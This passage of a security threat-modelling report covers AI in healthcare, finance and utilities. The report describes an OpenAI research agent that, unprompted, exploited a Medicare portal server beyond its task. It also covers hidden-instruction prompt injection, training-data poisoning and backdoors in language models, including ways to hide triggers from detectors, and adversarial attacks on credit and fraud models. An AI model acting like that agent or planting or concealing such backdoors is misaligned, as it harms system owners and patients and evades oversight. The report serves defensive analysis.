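With this analysis, the assessor finds both the false letter that fitted badly into STRIDE-AI and the invented allergy, which no list of attack techniques would suggest. The analysis also applies if the model omits an allergy by mistake. However, extracting patient records from the model does not change any prescription, so the assessor will miss that attack unless step 1 lists loss of privacy. Hallajiyan and colleagues add that the last two steps require security expertise, which developers of medical models often lack.

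The methods work better together. *ISADM* (Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues, 2025) combines STRIDE with ATT&CK for financial firms because STRIDE starts from a system's assets and gives little help with outside adversaries, while ATT&CK covers adversaries but is weak on assets. The combined method links each element of the data-flow diagram to attack techniques and then to countermeasures, and ranks the techniques by how often known attackers use them. This ranking is harder to justify for AI components, because a new attack has no record of use and would rank last. For the summariser, an assessor could begin with STPA-Sec to decide which outcomes matter, apply STRIDE-AI at each boundary, and use ATLAS to work out how an attacker would cause those outcomes.

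### Attack scenarios written by a language model

Hallajiyan and colleagues built SAMD to automate part of STPA-Sec for medical devices that contain a model. The tool looks for false data injection, in which an attacker replaces readings with false values to mislead the system that uses them. In one of their examples, a glucose meter sends readings to a phone, which passes them to a model in the cloud that calculates an insulin dose. An attacker who alters the readings between the meter and the phone can change the dose without tampering with the model. The model's developer may not know which brand of meter a patient will use.

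SAMD extracts the technologies that a device uses from its documentation. It then searches a public database for the ten most recent vulnerabilities in each technology and uses a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out those that could let an attacker falsify data. For these vulnerabilities, GPT-4o writes an attack scenario in five stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

The researchers tested SAMD on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Between them, the devices recommend insulin doses, measure bone density, detect diabetic eye disease, score embryos, and monitor pulse and breathing by video. SAMD found all 30 technologies mentioned in the documents, though manufacturers keep some details confidential. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57 as relevant. The researchers confirmed 36 of those 57, a precision of 63.2%.

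They also checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities that SAMD had rejected and found none that it should have kept. That sample is too small to rule out omissions. If 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The search also covered only the ten most recent vulnerabilities for each technology.

The 95.3% accuracy figure for the scenarios is the plain average of five device scores. Four devices scored 100%, but the eye-disease system scored 76.5% and accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, 32 of 36 were correct, or 89%. Two other language models checked whether each step fitted the description of the device and the vulnerability, and a scenario counted as correct if both accepted every step. None of the attacks was carried out, so the figure measures how plausible the scenarios are, not whether the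 attacks would succeed.

Plausible errors can be hard to spot. One of the five examples that the researchers reviewed by hand pairs the eye-disease system's Linux operating system with CVE-2019-0708, a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The mistake may be in the scenario or only in the published table, but either way it takes someone who knows the flaw to notice it. Beyer warns that language models used carelessly can invent details of a system's architecture and produce attack trees that look elegant but would not work in practice.

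SAMD took about three minutes to analyze the eye-disease system, and the researchers estimate that manual analysis would take five and a half hours. This speed makes it useful for a first draft, but Hallajiyan and colleagues still recommend a final human review. SAMD covers only known technical vulnerabilities, so it would miss a patient who types a false statement into a message.

### What the healthcare attack record covers

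*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* provides evidence about criminal groups and states. It covers 2017 to 2024 and combines ATT&CK with two US government vulnerability databases. Each of its 1,214 records pairs a technique with one of 44 "entities" that sources have linked to attacks on healthcare: 25 attacker groups, 14 families of malicious software and 5 campaigns. The records are not incidents, so the number of hospitals a group attacked does not affect how much it counts in the data.

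The most common technique in the study's main ranking is copying tools into a compromised network, which 22 of the 44 entities did. Nineteen ran commands through PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, and 19 looked up network settings. Fifteen exploited an application that faced the public internet, 12 logged in with valid accounts and 11 sent malicious email attachments. For a few techniques, the study's text gives lower counts than the ranking does, so small differences in rank mean little.

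The study also reports that techniques for gaining initial access fell from 9% of the total to zero, which it interprets as a shift towards stealth. But it dates techniques by when MITRE created their catalogue entries, and it acknowledges that these dates partly reflect the pace of publication. The fall therefore does not show that attackers have stopped breaking into hospitals' systems.

The researchers assign the techniques to five attack surfaces in clinical AI, including the pipeline that carries health records into training, the interface through which other software queries a model, and the model supply chain. They conclude from this that defenders face the same adversary as before on a larger attack surface. They link ordinary intrusions to AI partly through 33 cross-references that MITRE publishes between ATLAS and ATT&CK. Only six of the 23 widespread techniques in the main ranking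 have such a cross-reference. The researchers inferred the links for the other 17, including the top-ranked technique, and describe these links as weaker.

The conclusion is reasonable for attacks that begin with an intrusion. Someone who steals a clerk's password to edit a patient's notes uses the same technique whether a person or a model reads those notes, and the hospital can use the same monitoring to catch the intruder.

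However, the study cannot show that AI brings no new adversaries, because it includes only entities that sources had already tied to attacks on healthcare. Some attackers do not need to break in, such as a patient who plants an instruction in a message to their doctor, a labeller who mislabels images, or a supplier who ships a tampered model. The people who held up masks to ID.me's cameras also went through the service's normal process. A catalogue of intruders would not include any of these people, and a monitor that looks for stolen passwords or suspicious commands would not flag them. The study acknowledges that its detection measures need to be supplemented with controls on models and data pipelines. It also notes that the harm may differ, since a stolen login to a system that manages models could lead to worse diagnoses without a visible data breach.

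### Demonstrations and documented attacks

A threat model should record whether anyone has carried out each attack outside a test. Much of the evidence on clinical AI comes from laboratories. An experiment can show that an attack works under certain conditions, but not that anyone with the necessary access wants to carry it out. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on healthcare AI, found that the research covered clinical settings and attackers very unevenly.

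Researchers have also shown weaknesses in products the public already uses. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025) describes how researchers placed an invisible instruction in a web page, which Microsoft's Copilot assistant followed when a user asked it to summarise the page. Amanna and Shinde argue that a note in a patient's record could mislead a clinical summariser in the same way, though they do not report testing one.

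The largest documented attacks on healthcare did not need an AI component. In 2024 a criminal group used stolen credentials to break into Change Healthcare, a US payment processor, through a remote-access portal that reportedly lacked a second login check. The attack disrupted billing and payments across the country for weeks, and the breach affected 192.7 million people.

Amanna and Shinde, who work at Google Cloud, wrote in November 2025 that there had been no publicly documented large-scale healthcare data breach directly attributed to an exploit specific to generative AI. They said this was because such systems were new in clinical use. In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI got into an ordinary web server at an Australian Medicare portal. This incident does not contradict them, because no attacker exploited a generative model and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient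 records.

The November 2025 statement covers only data breaches before its date, so it would not include a corrupted summary that led to the wrong treatment. Attributing harm to an attack also requires tracing it back to the model, and Amanna and Shinde themselves point out that it is extremely difficult to prove from ordinary logs how a piece of text manipulated a model. A hospital therefore can't take the lack of attributed cases as proof that nobody has tried an attack.

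### The Medicare portal incident

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to do ordinary research into how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then moved on to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password.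 It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways, and apologised. OpenAI told Services Australia by email on 10 September that there was no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement, as relayed by IT-Online, includes credentials among the items the model retrieved.

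OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, during a retrospective review, but waited almost another month before emailing a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

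As far as the published accounts show, nobody had attacked the agent or told it to break into anything, but to Services Australia it was an intruder. Its technique was familiar, since 15 of the 44 entities in the healthcare study also exploited public-facing applications. An attacker table that begins with hostile goals has no row for this unfamiliar kind of actor, whose goal was to answer a question about spending. Its access was a public website, and its knowledge of web servers was enough to exploit a flaw in one.

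STPA-Sec can identify such an actor because an action can be unsafe even when no attacker caused it. An organisation that runs agents should therefore give each one a row in its threat model, listing every system the agent can access. The bank's document agent only needs to read payslips. If it can also browse the internet, the assessor should ask what it might do when a payslip is illegible and the form still requires an income figure.

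## Poisoned training data and tampered models

Some attackers never interact with the AI component while it is running. For example, an insider who labels past loans for a bank can change what the next credit model learns.

Suppose the insider changes "defaulted" to "repaid" on some old loans. The false labels enter the training set along with thousands of genuine ones. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to bring its answers closer to the labels, so the false labels push the model towards wrong answers. Even if someone later corrects the loan records, the model stays wrong until the bank retrains it.

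The effect depends on which records the insider changes. Random changes cause general degradation, making the model worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Changing only the loans to one kind of business causes a targeted error: the model underrates the risk of those businesses but scores everyone else much as before. To plant a backdoor, the insider needs an accomplice who puts the same unusual detail in several applications. If the insider labels all those loans "repaid", the model may associate the detail with repayment and give a good score to any later applicant who includes it.

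### Why validation can miss the damage

Validation has the best chance of finding general degradation, because the model does worse on ordinary cases. But the validation labels have to be right. Many teams set aside a random part of their data for validation, and if the insider has already falsified labels, that part will contain some of them. A model that has learned to call a bad loan good will then match the false label, and the team will count its answer as correct. The bank can guard against this by comparing a sample of labels with another source, such as its ledger of actual repayments.

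Validation can miss a backdoor even when every label is correct. Suppose the backdoor's trigger is a combination of details that occurs by chance in one of every 20,000 applications. A validation sample of 10,000 has about a 39% chance of including at least one. A single such case lowers measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which gives nobody a reason to investigate. An attacker can avoid even this small risk of detection by choosing a trigger that never occurs by chance.

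*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows that models with a backdoor can score about the same on general benchmarks as models without one. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training data of language models that they later trained to turn requests into computer commands. After the first stage of training, models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% with a backdoor and 58.3% without one. On a standard set of ordinary requests, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's output.

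Some backdoors are easier to detect. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored language models, reports that some scored very differently on truthfulness tests, and that poisoned models became easier to persuade to break their safety rules. A large unexplained change on such a test deserves investigation.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that, to poison a language model, an attacker would have to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection taken largely from the public web.

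The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the data and ran each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times, which gave 72 models.

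The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, but with 100 the attack didn't work.

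The difference between a fixed share and a fixed count grows with the dataset. Let $T$ be the number of training tokens, $L$ the average length of a poisoned document and $p$ the share of the data that an attacker must control. Then

$$N_{\text{fixed share}} = \frac{pT}{L}, \qquad \text{share of } 250 \text{ documents} = \frac{250\,L}{T}$$

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives these figures:

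| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed if the attacker must control 0.1% | Share of the data in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 0.00016% |

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would require almost 22 times as many documents as the smallest. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the work stays the same as models grow, while the public web offers more places to plant them. Anthropic points out that the number of documents was probably never the main obstacle, since an attacker first has to get material into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer.

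Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller tests. One backdoor switched a model's output from English to German. Another made a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests. They planted the second backdoor during fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A plausible reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to undo what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones.

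The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested made models produce gibberish, which a clinician would notice immediately. A hospital has more reason to fear a subtle backdoor, such as one that makes a model omit one class of drug from its summaries, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to do that. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about backdoors that steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test models larger than 13 billion parameters or examine whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

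*SilentCall* (2026) fills some of these gaps by testing whether poisoned data could teach a model with 4 billion parameters a more complex behaviour, making hidden calls to a software tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but 250 is clearly not a universal threshold. Near the boundary, the result depended on the run's random seed, and developers would have had no warning from the training loss, the error they watch during training.

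*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed its backdoors through three later stages of training and found that they worked more often in larger models. A poisoned base model could therefore plausibly carry harmful behaviour into a finished assistant. However, the study poisoned 0.1% of the data, roughly 30 to 600 times the share in the 250-document experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to produce this effect.

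### Medical misinformation without a trigger

False text can also do harm without a backdoor. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a *Nature Medicine* study, summarised in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. In one test they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying the articles cost US$5 to generate and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

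Poisoning did not change performance on general language benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review. NYU Langone, the medical centre where part of the team works, reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models also failed to detect the poisoned ones. A model can score well on such a test and still give false answers on a topic that few of the questions cover.

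The 0.001% figure is not a threshold for every dataset. In a dataset of one trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 20,000 articles of the same length, but 2,000 might still be enough if the count matters more than the share. However, the misinformation articles compete with genuine writing about vaccines, so clean data could dilute them more than it dilutes a backdoor whose trigger appears in no genuine text.

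Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, so it missed about one in 12. The review puts the check's precision, the share of flagged outputs that were harmful, at 81.3%, but the score it gives for precision and detection rate combined, 85.7%, implies a precision nearer 80%. With either figure, about one alarm in five is false.

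The check works without anyone finding the poisoned documents, which is useful if they entered the training data years ago. But it can only test statements that the graph covers. It might flag a false claim about a vaccine, but not a summary that leaves out a patient's allergy, because a graph of general medical knowledge doesn't contain that patient's history.

### Triggers in ordinary clinical language

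Many defences against backdoors look for words that seem out of place. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) presents three attacks designed to evade these defences. The name of a fictional social media platform made a mental-health classifier label people addicted to social media as healthy. The word "fever" pushed a diagnostic model towards a diagnosis of hypertension. Terms related to eyesight made a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider.

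"Fever" has a disadvantage for the attacker because it also occurs in ordinary test records. A validator who compared the model's accuracy on records with and without the word might notice the error. This comparison would not expose the invented platform name, which would be absent from ordinary test records.

SCOUT, the defence that Afane and colleagues propose, searches the training data before fine-tuning. It trains a small temporary model, removes words from the examples one at a time and records how much each removal changes the model's output:

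$$S(w, x, c) = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus w)$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the temporary model's score for answer $c$, which an attacker might want to promote, and $x \setminus w$ is example $x$ without the word $w$. SCOUT averages $S$ over all examples labelled $c$ that contain $w$. It treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers and deletes every example labelled $c$ that contains one. The organisation then trains its real model on the remaining data.

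Without a defence, the backdoors in the two classification tasks worked on 69 to 100% of inputs with the trigger. With the SCOUT defence, they worked on 25 to 44%. In seven small chatbots, the attack success rate was 31 to 100% before SCOUT and 0 to 52% after. SCOUT did at least as well as the best of four other defences in 10 of the 13 combinations of attack and model. The improvement is substantial, but a hospital couldn't rely on a diagnostic model whose backdoor still works on a quarter of inputs with the trigger.

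SCOUT works best when the trigger is a single word. In tests of older attacks that used rare words, the attacks still succeeded 3 to 24% of the time after SCOUT was applied. When the trigger was a style of writing, they succeeded 42 to 67% of the time, probably because no single word carries a style. SCOUT chooses suspicious words by their averages, and some words always have the highest averages, so it deletes examples even from clean data. A hospital therefore can't use SCOUT to find out whether anyone has poisoned its records.

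Afane and colleagues poisoned 5 to 10% of the training data, which would be about 230 to 460 of the 4,554 texts in the mental-health dataset. They used small models and left for future research how SCOUT performs against attackers who know about it and adapt to it.

### Entry points in hospitals, banks and utilities

Hospitals give many people legitimate access to data that may later train a model. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) mentions radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators. In one of the paper's eight scenarios, an insider slips 250 to 300 altered images into the archive that a hospital uses to retrain a pneumonia classifier. In another, an insider corrupts the feedback that a hospital uses to adapt a clinical language model.

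The attack scenarios are hypothetical, and much of the evidence behind them comes from general image and text benchmarks. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurement, that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack. An assessor can use the scenarios to find entry points but not to estimate how often attacks succeed.

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own patients' data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, who combines them. This keeps patients' images private, but it also prevents the coordinator from checking them for poisoning. If 50 hospitals have 20,000 images each and one hospital's set includes 250 poisoned images, these make up 1.25% of that hospital's data but only 0.025% of the total. Some methods of combining the changes limit the influence of unusual ones, but Abtahi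 and colleagues note that an attacker can keep a malicious change within the normal range.

The labels used to train the bank's fraud model depend on earlier actions by the bank and its customers. If the bank treats undisputed payments as legitimate, a criminal who controls both the sending and receiving accounts can create "legitimate" examples at will. A dishonest customer could instead dispute genuine payments to a shop so that the next model holds that shop's payments. As with declined loans, the bank may never learn whether the payments it holds were fraudulent. If it labels them all as fraud, the next model will be trained to repeat the old model's mistakes. The bank could release a small random sample of the low-value payments it would otherwise hold, which would cost some money but produce labels that do not depend on the old model's decisions.

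The utility's load forecaster learns from years of stored meter readings. False readings can mislead operators on the day they arrive, and they stay in the archive after someone repairs the meter. Suppose a simple forecaster averages the demand on 20 past cold evenings. The true demand was 80 megawatts each time, but someone lowered five of the readings to 40. The forecast falls to 70 megawatts. If the archive held 200 such evenings, the same five false readings would lower the forecast only to 79.

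Clean data weakens the effect of the false readings here because all the true readings from cold evenings contradict them. A more flexible forecaster could still learn a backdoor, such as one triggered only by a rare combination of weather and date. The utility can compare a district's archived readings with separate measurements of the power that flowed into the district. This would reveal the false readings unless the attacker had altered both.

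### Tampered weights and suppliers' models

An attacker who can alter a finished model doesn't need to poison its training data, so filtering that data doesn't prevent the attack. In the 2024 paper *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a language model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

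A shared base model gives an attacker several chances to do this. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that researchers tend to share the parameters of large language models because training one from scratch takes so much computing power, and that clinical researchers often adapt shared models for tasks such as summarising notes. The hospital's record summariser might pass through four organisations. One trains the base model, another adapts it to medical text, a vendor builds it into a product, and the hospital fine-tunes it on local notes. Anyone with write access at any step could alter the weights. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that one compromised medical base model could affect 50 to 200 institutions, though this figure too comes from a hypothetical scenario.

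### What each defence can miss

Provenance records show where each piece of data or model version came from, who changed it and when. A hospital that catches a dishonest employee can use these records to find everything that person contributed. But the records don't show whether an authorised person, such as the insider who labels loans, entered something false.

A digital signature lets a hospital confirm that a model file comes from the supplier and has not changed since the supplier signed it. Checking the signature would stop an attacker who replaces the file in a public repository. It would not reveal a backdoor that entered through the supplier's training data or staff before the signing, because the poisoned model would still carry a valid signature.

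Data filters remove suspicious examples before training. They may find duplicates, nonsense or labels that conflict with the content, but a carefully written false record can look normal. Filtering can fail even when the examples contain nothing false. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A "student" model trained on this data also showed the preference, even when the researchers filtered the data first. The effect did not occur when the two models were built from different original models. An organisation that trains a model on another model's output therefore cannot rule out an unwanted trait just by reading the data.

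Trigger searches examine the finished model, which is often all a supplier's customer has. Trying every possible phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^3$, or 125 trillion, three-token phrases, and testing a million per second would take about four years. Researchers therefore look for traces of the trigger inside the model.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that finds traces of a backdoor without running the model. The method ranks tokens by a statistic calculated from the weights, and its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. When the attacker retrained the relevant part of the model on clean data to hide the traces, the method still succeeded in 10 of 12 cases. But when the attacker trained the model to keep that statistic low, the method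 found neither of the two backdoors, both of which still worked every time. A clean result from a trigger search is therefore weak evidence against an attacker who knows which search the hospital uses.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a large US research programme on the problem, similarly describes backdoors as difficult to detect and remove, and calls for defences at every stage of the supply chain.

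Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued its pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, and they don't claim that clean training always removes a backdoor. An organisation can also train a new model from scratch, but any poisoned records it missed may recreate the backdoor. Few hospitals could retrain a supplier's base model, and any retrained model needs a new assessment.

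Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with those of its earlier versions and other vendors' models, and asking clinicians to review cases where the models disagree. This might reveal a sudden change in how a classifier treats one group of patients, even if nobody knew the trigger. The proposal is untested, and models trained on the same poisoned records could all give the same wrong answer.

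## Attacks on clinical and financial prediction models in use

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data or weights can still choose what to show it. Let $x$ be a genuine case and $f(x)$ the model's decision about it. An adversarial input is an altered case $x + d$ that meets four conditions:

$$f(x+d) \neq f(x), \qquad \|d\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+d \in \mathcal{C}, \qquad d_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \in I$$

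The attack changes the decision while keeping the alteration $d$ within a size limit $\varepsilon$. The altered case belongs to $\mathcal{C}$, the set of cases that could exist. The attacker does not change any feature in $I$, the set of features they cannot change. For an image, $\varepsilon$ is usually the largest change to a pixel that a viewer would overlook. For a loan application, it reflects how far the applicant can move from what they want or can plausibly claim.

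Suppose a bank approves loan applications that score at least 600 points. Its model starts from 700 and subtracts 4 points for every $1,000 requested, 30 points if the money is for starting a business, and 40 points for each recent missed payment. An applicant with one recent missed payment requests $20,000 to start a business. The score is 700 − 80 − 30 − 40 = 550, so the bank declines the application.

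Removing the missed payment would gain the most points, but the credit bureau holds that record, so it belongs to $I$. The applicant can instead change the stated purpose to home repairs, which raises the score to 580, and reduce the request to $15,000, which raises it to 600 and leads the bank to approve the application.

The altered application must also be consistent. At 1% interest a month over three years, the monthly instalment is about $664 on a $20,000 loan and about $498 on a $15,000 loan. An application for $15,000 with an instalment of $664 lies outside $\mathcal{C}$, and the bank's software could reject it before the model scored it.

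One of the two changes is a lie, but the other, asking for a smaller loan, does make the loan easier to repay, unless the applicant borrows the other $5,000 elsewhere. An assessor should therefore check whether a change alters the real risk or only the model's estimate of it.

### FraudBench

Tests that ignore what applicants can change, or which records can exist, may mislead about a model's robustness. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these constraints matter on four public datasets. They used a tenth of each dataset and held back a fifth of that for testing.

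They tested a small neural network, XGBoost (a model built from many decision trees, of a type common in fraud detection) and an ensemble that averaged the predictions of these two and a logistic regression. Their main attack, CAPGD, uses the model's gradients, which show how its output would respond to a small change in each feature. It took ten steps and could move each processed feature by at most 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical feature. XGBoost has no gradients, so they also used Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. They ran a third attack, HopSkipJump, on only some combinations because it requires a lot of computation.

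They counted success in three ways:

- Protocol A lets the attack produce any record within the size limit, possible or not.
- Protocol B runs the same attack and then discards the impossible records.
- Protocol C applies the constraints during the attack. Version C1 repairs the record after every step, and version C2 also freezes the features that the attacker cannot change.

One step of C2 is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{G}}\left(\mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + m \odot \Delta^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

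Here $\Delta^{(t)}$ is the attack's proposed change, and the mask $m$ multiplies it by 1 for features the attacker can alter and by 0 for the rest. $\mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}$ brings the result back within the size limit, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{G}}$ corrects values that break the rules, for example by recalculating the instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term.

The table shows how many altered records both changed the neural network's decision and satisfied the dataset's rules. The counts are averages over three runs with CAPGD.

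| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Protocols A and B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0 | not run | not run |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD, Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club loans, the number of valid altered records that changed the model's decision rose from 3.7 without constraints to 2,832.3 under C2, with the same model and size limit. An unconstrained attack changes the amount, rate and instalment separately, so the three almost never fit the repayment formula. The unconstrained attack still changed thousands of decisions, but only 0.1% of the altered records were valid. Under C1, 73.2% were valid, which implies about 2,830 changed decisions in total, almost the same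 as under C2, where all were valid. The constraints therefore raised the count by making the attack produce records that a lender's checks would accept, rather than by making the model easier to fool. The count was probably higher under C2 than under C1 because C2's mask froze credit-bureau fields that C1 could change into impossible combinations, such as more open accounts than total accounts.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect and cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that much of the predictive information there is in features the payer cannot alter. The Lending Club model relied more on features borrowers control. A bank can't tell which case applies to its model until it has listed the features each attacker can change.

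The counts include changed decisions in either direction, so some of the 2,832 may be good loans that the model began to reject, which no applicant would want. The size limit also excludes an obvious lie, misstating the loan's purpose, because the datasets code categories as 0 or 1 and a change of at most 0.1 cannot turn one purpose into another. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the limit does not represent an attacker's financial costs.

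The choice of protocol can change which model a bank would buy. Under Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last with Protocol A, but Protocol B reversed the order. However, Protocol B mostly removes the attack. For the neural network under CAPGD, no altered IEEE-CIS record passed the filter, and the score was the same as on ordinary data. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with Protocol C, so they have no result for XGBoost on its own under the most realistic protocol.

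They also compared defences using PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks the cases it should catch above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of such cases in the data. In adversarial training, developers add altered examples with the correct labels to the training data. Under C2, this raised the neural network's score from 0.105 to 0.316 on the Lending Club loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. The Lending Club score without the defence was worse than chance, which would be about 0.20. Adversarial training did not help on CCFD, but that test set contained only about ten frauds, so its results are unstable.

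Simple input validation did not work. It replaced numerical values more than three standard deviations from the average with the nearest value inside that range. The Lending Club score stayed at 0.105, and the scores on the other three datasets fell. An attack that moves a feature by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely pushes it outside the range, and the rule also distorts genuine extreme values. The experiment did not test a different kind of validation, checking a stated income against a payroll record.

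### Training against one attack and facing another

FraudBench tested its defended models on the same kind of attack used to train them. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested models on attacks that differed from those used in training. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on almost 400,000 loans from Lending Club, a US company that arranged loans between individuals.

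Two of the attacks, FGSM and PGD, use the model's gradients to change an input within a fixed size limit. FGSM takes one step and PGD takes 40. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some features to their minimum or maximum without using gradients. Altered examples made up a fifth of the training set for each defended model.

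The table gives results for the transformer. The middle columns show ROC AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. PGD's results were almost the same as FGSM's.

| Trained on | Unaltered loans | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper | Defaults caught among unaltered loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 | 75.9% |
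| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 | 68.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 | 72.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 | 72.5% |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 | 75.0% |

Training against FGSM protected the transformer against PGD and helped against DeepFool, but it gave no protection against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on the noise did not help against the gradient attacks. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection. Niewzwaag and colleagues found the same general pattern in loans from another lender, Prosper. A bank that doesn't know how borrowers will manipulate their applications therefore has more reason to train its model on several attacks than on one.

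The score of 0.980 looks too good, because the model ranked manipulated applications more accurately than honest ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the fixed-size change left a pattern that the model learned to recognise. Only the defaulters' applications seem to have carried this pattern, since the gradient attacks were designed to make future defaulters look like good borrowers, and the share of good loans that the models classified correctly did not change. If good borrowers exaggerated their incomes too, the pattern would no longer distinguish defaulters from good borrowers. The researchers consider the smaller gain from DeepFool training more genuine, because DeepFool's changes stay close to the decision boundary.

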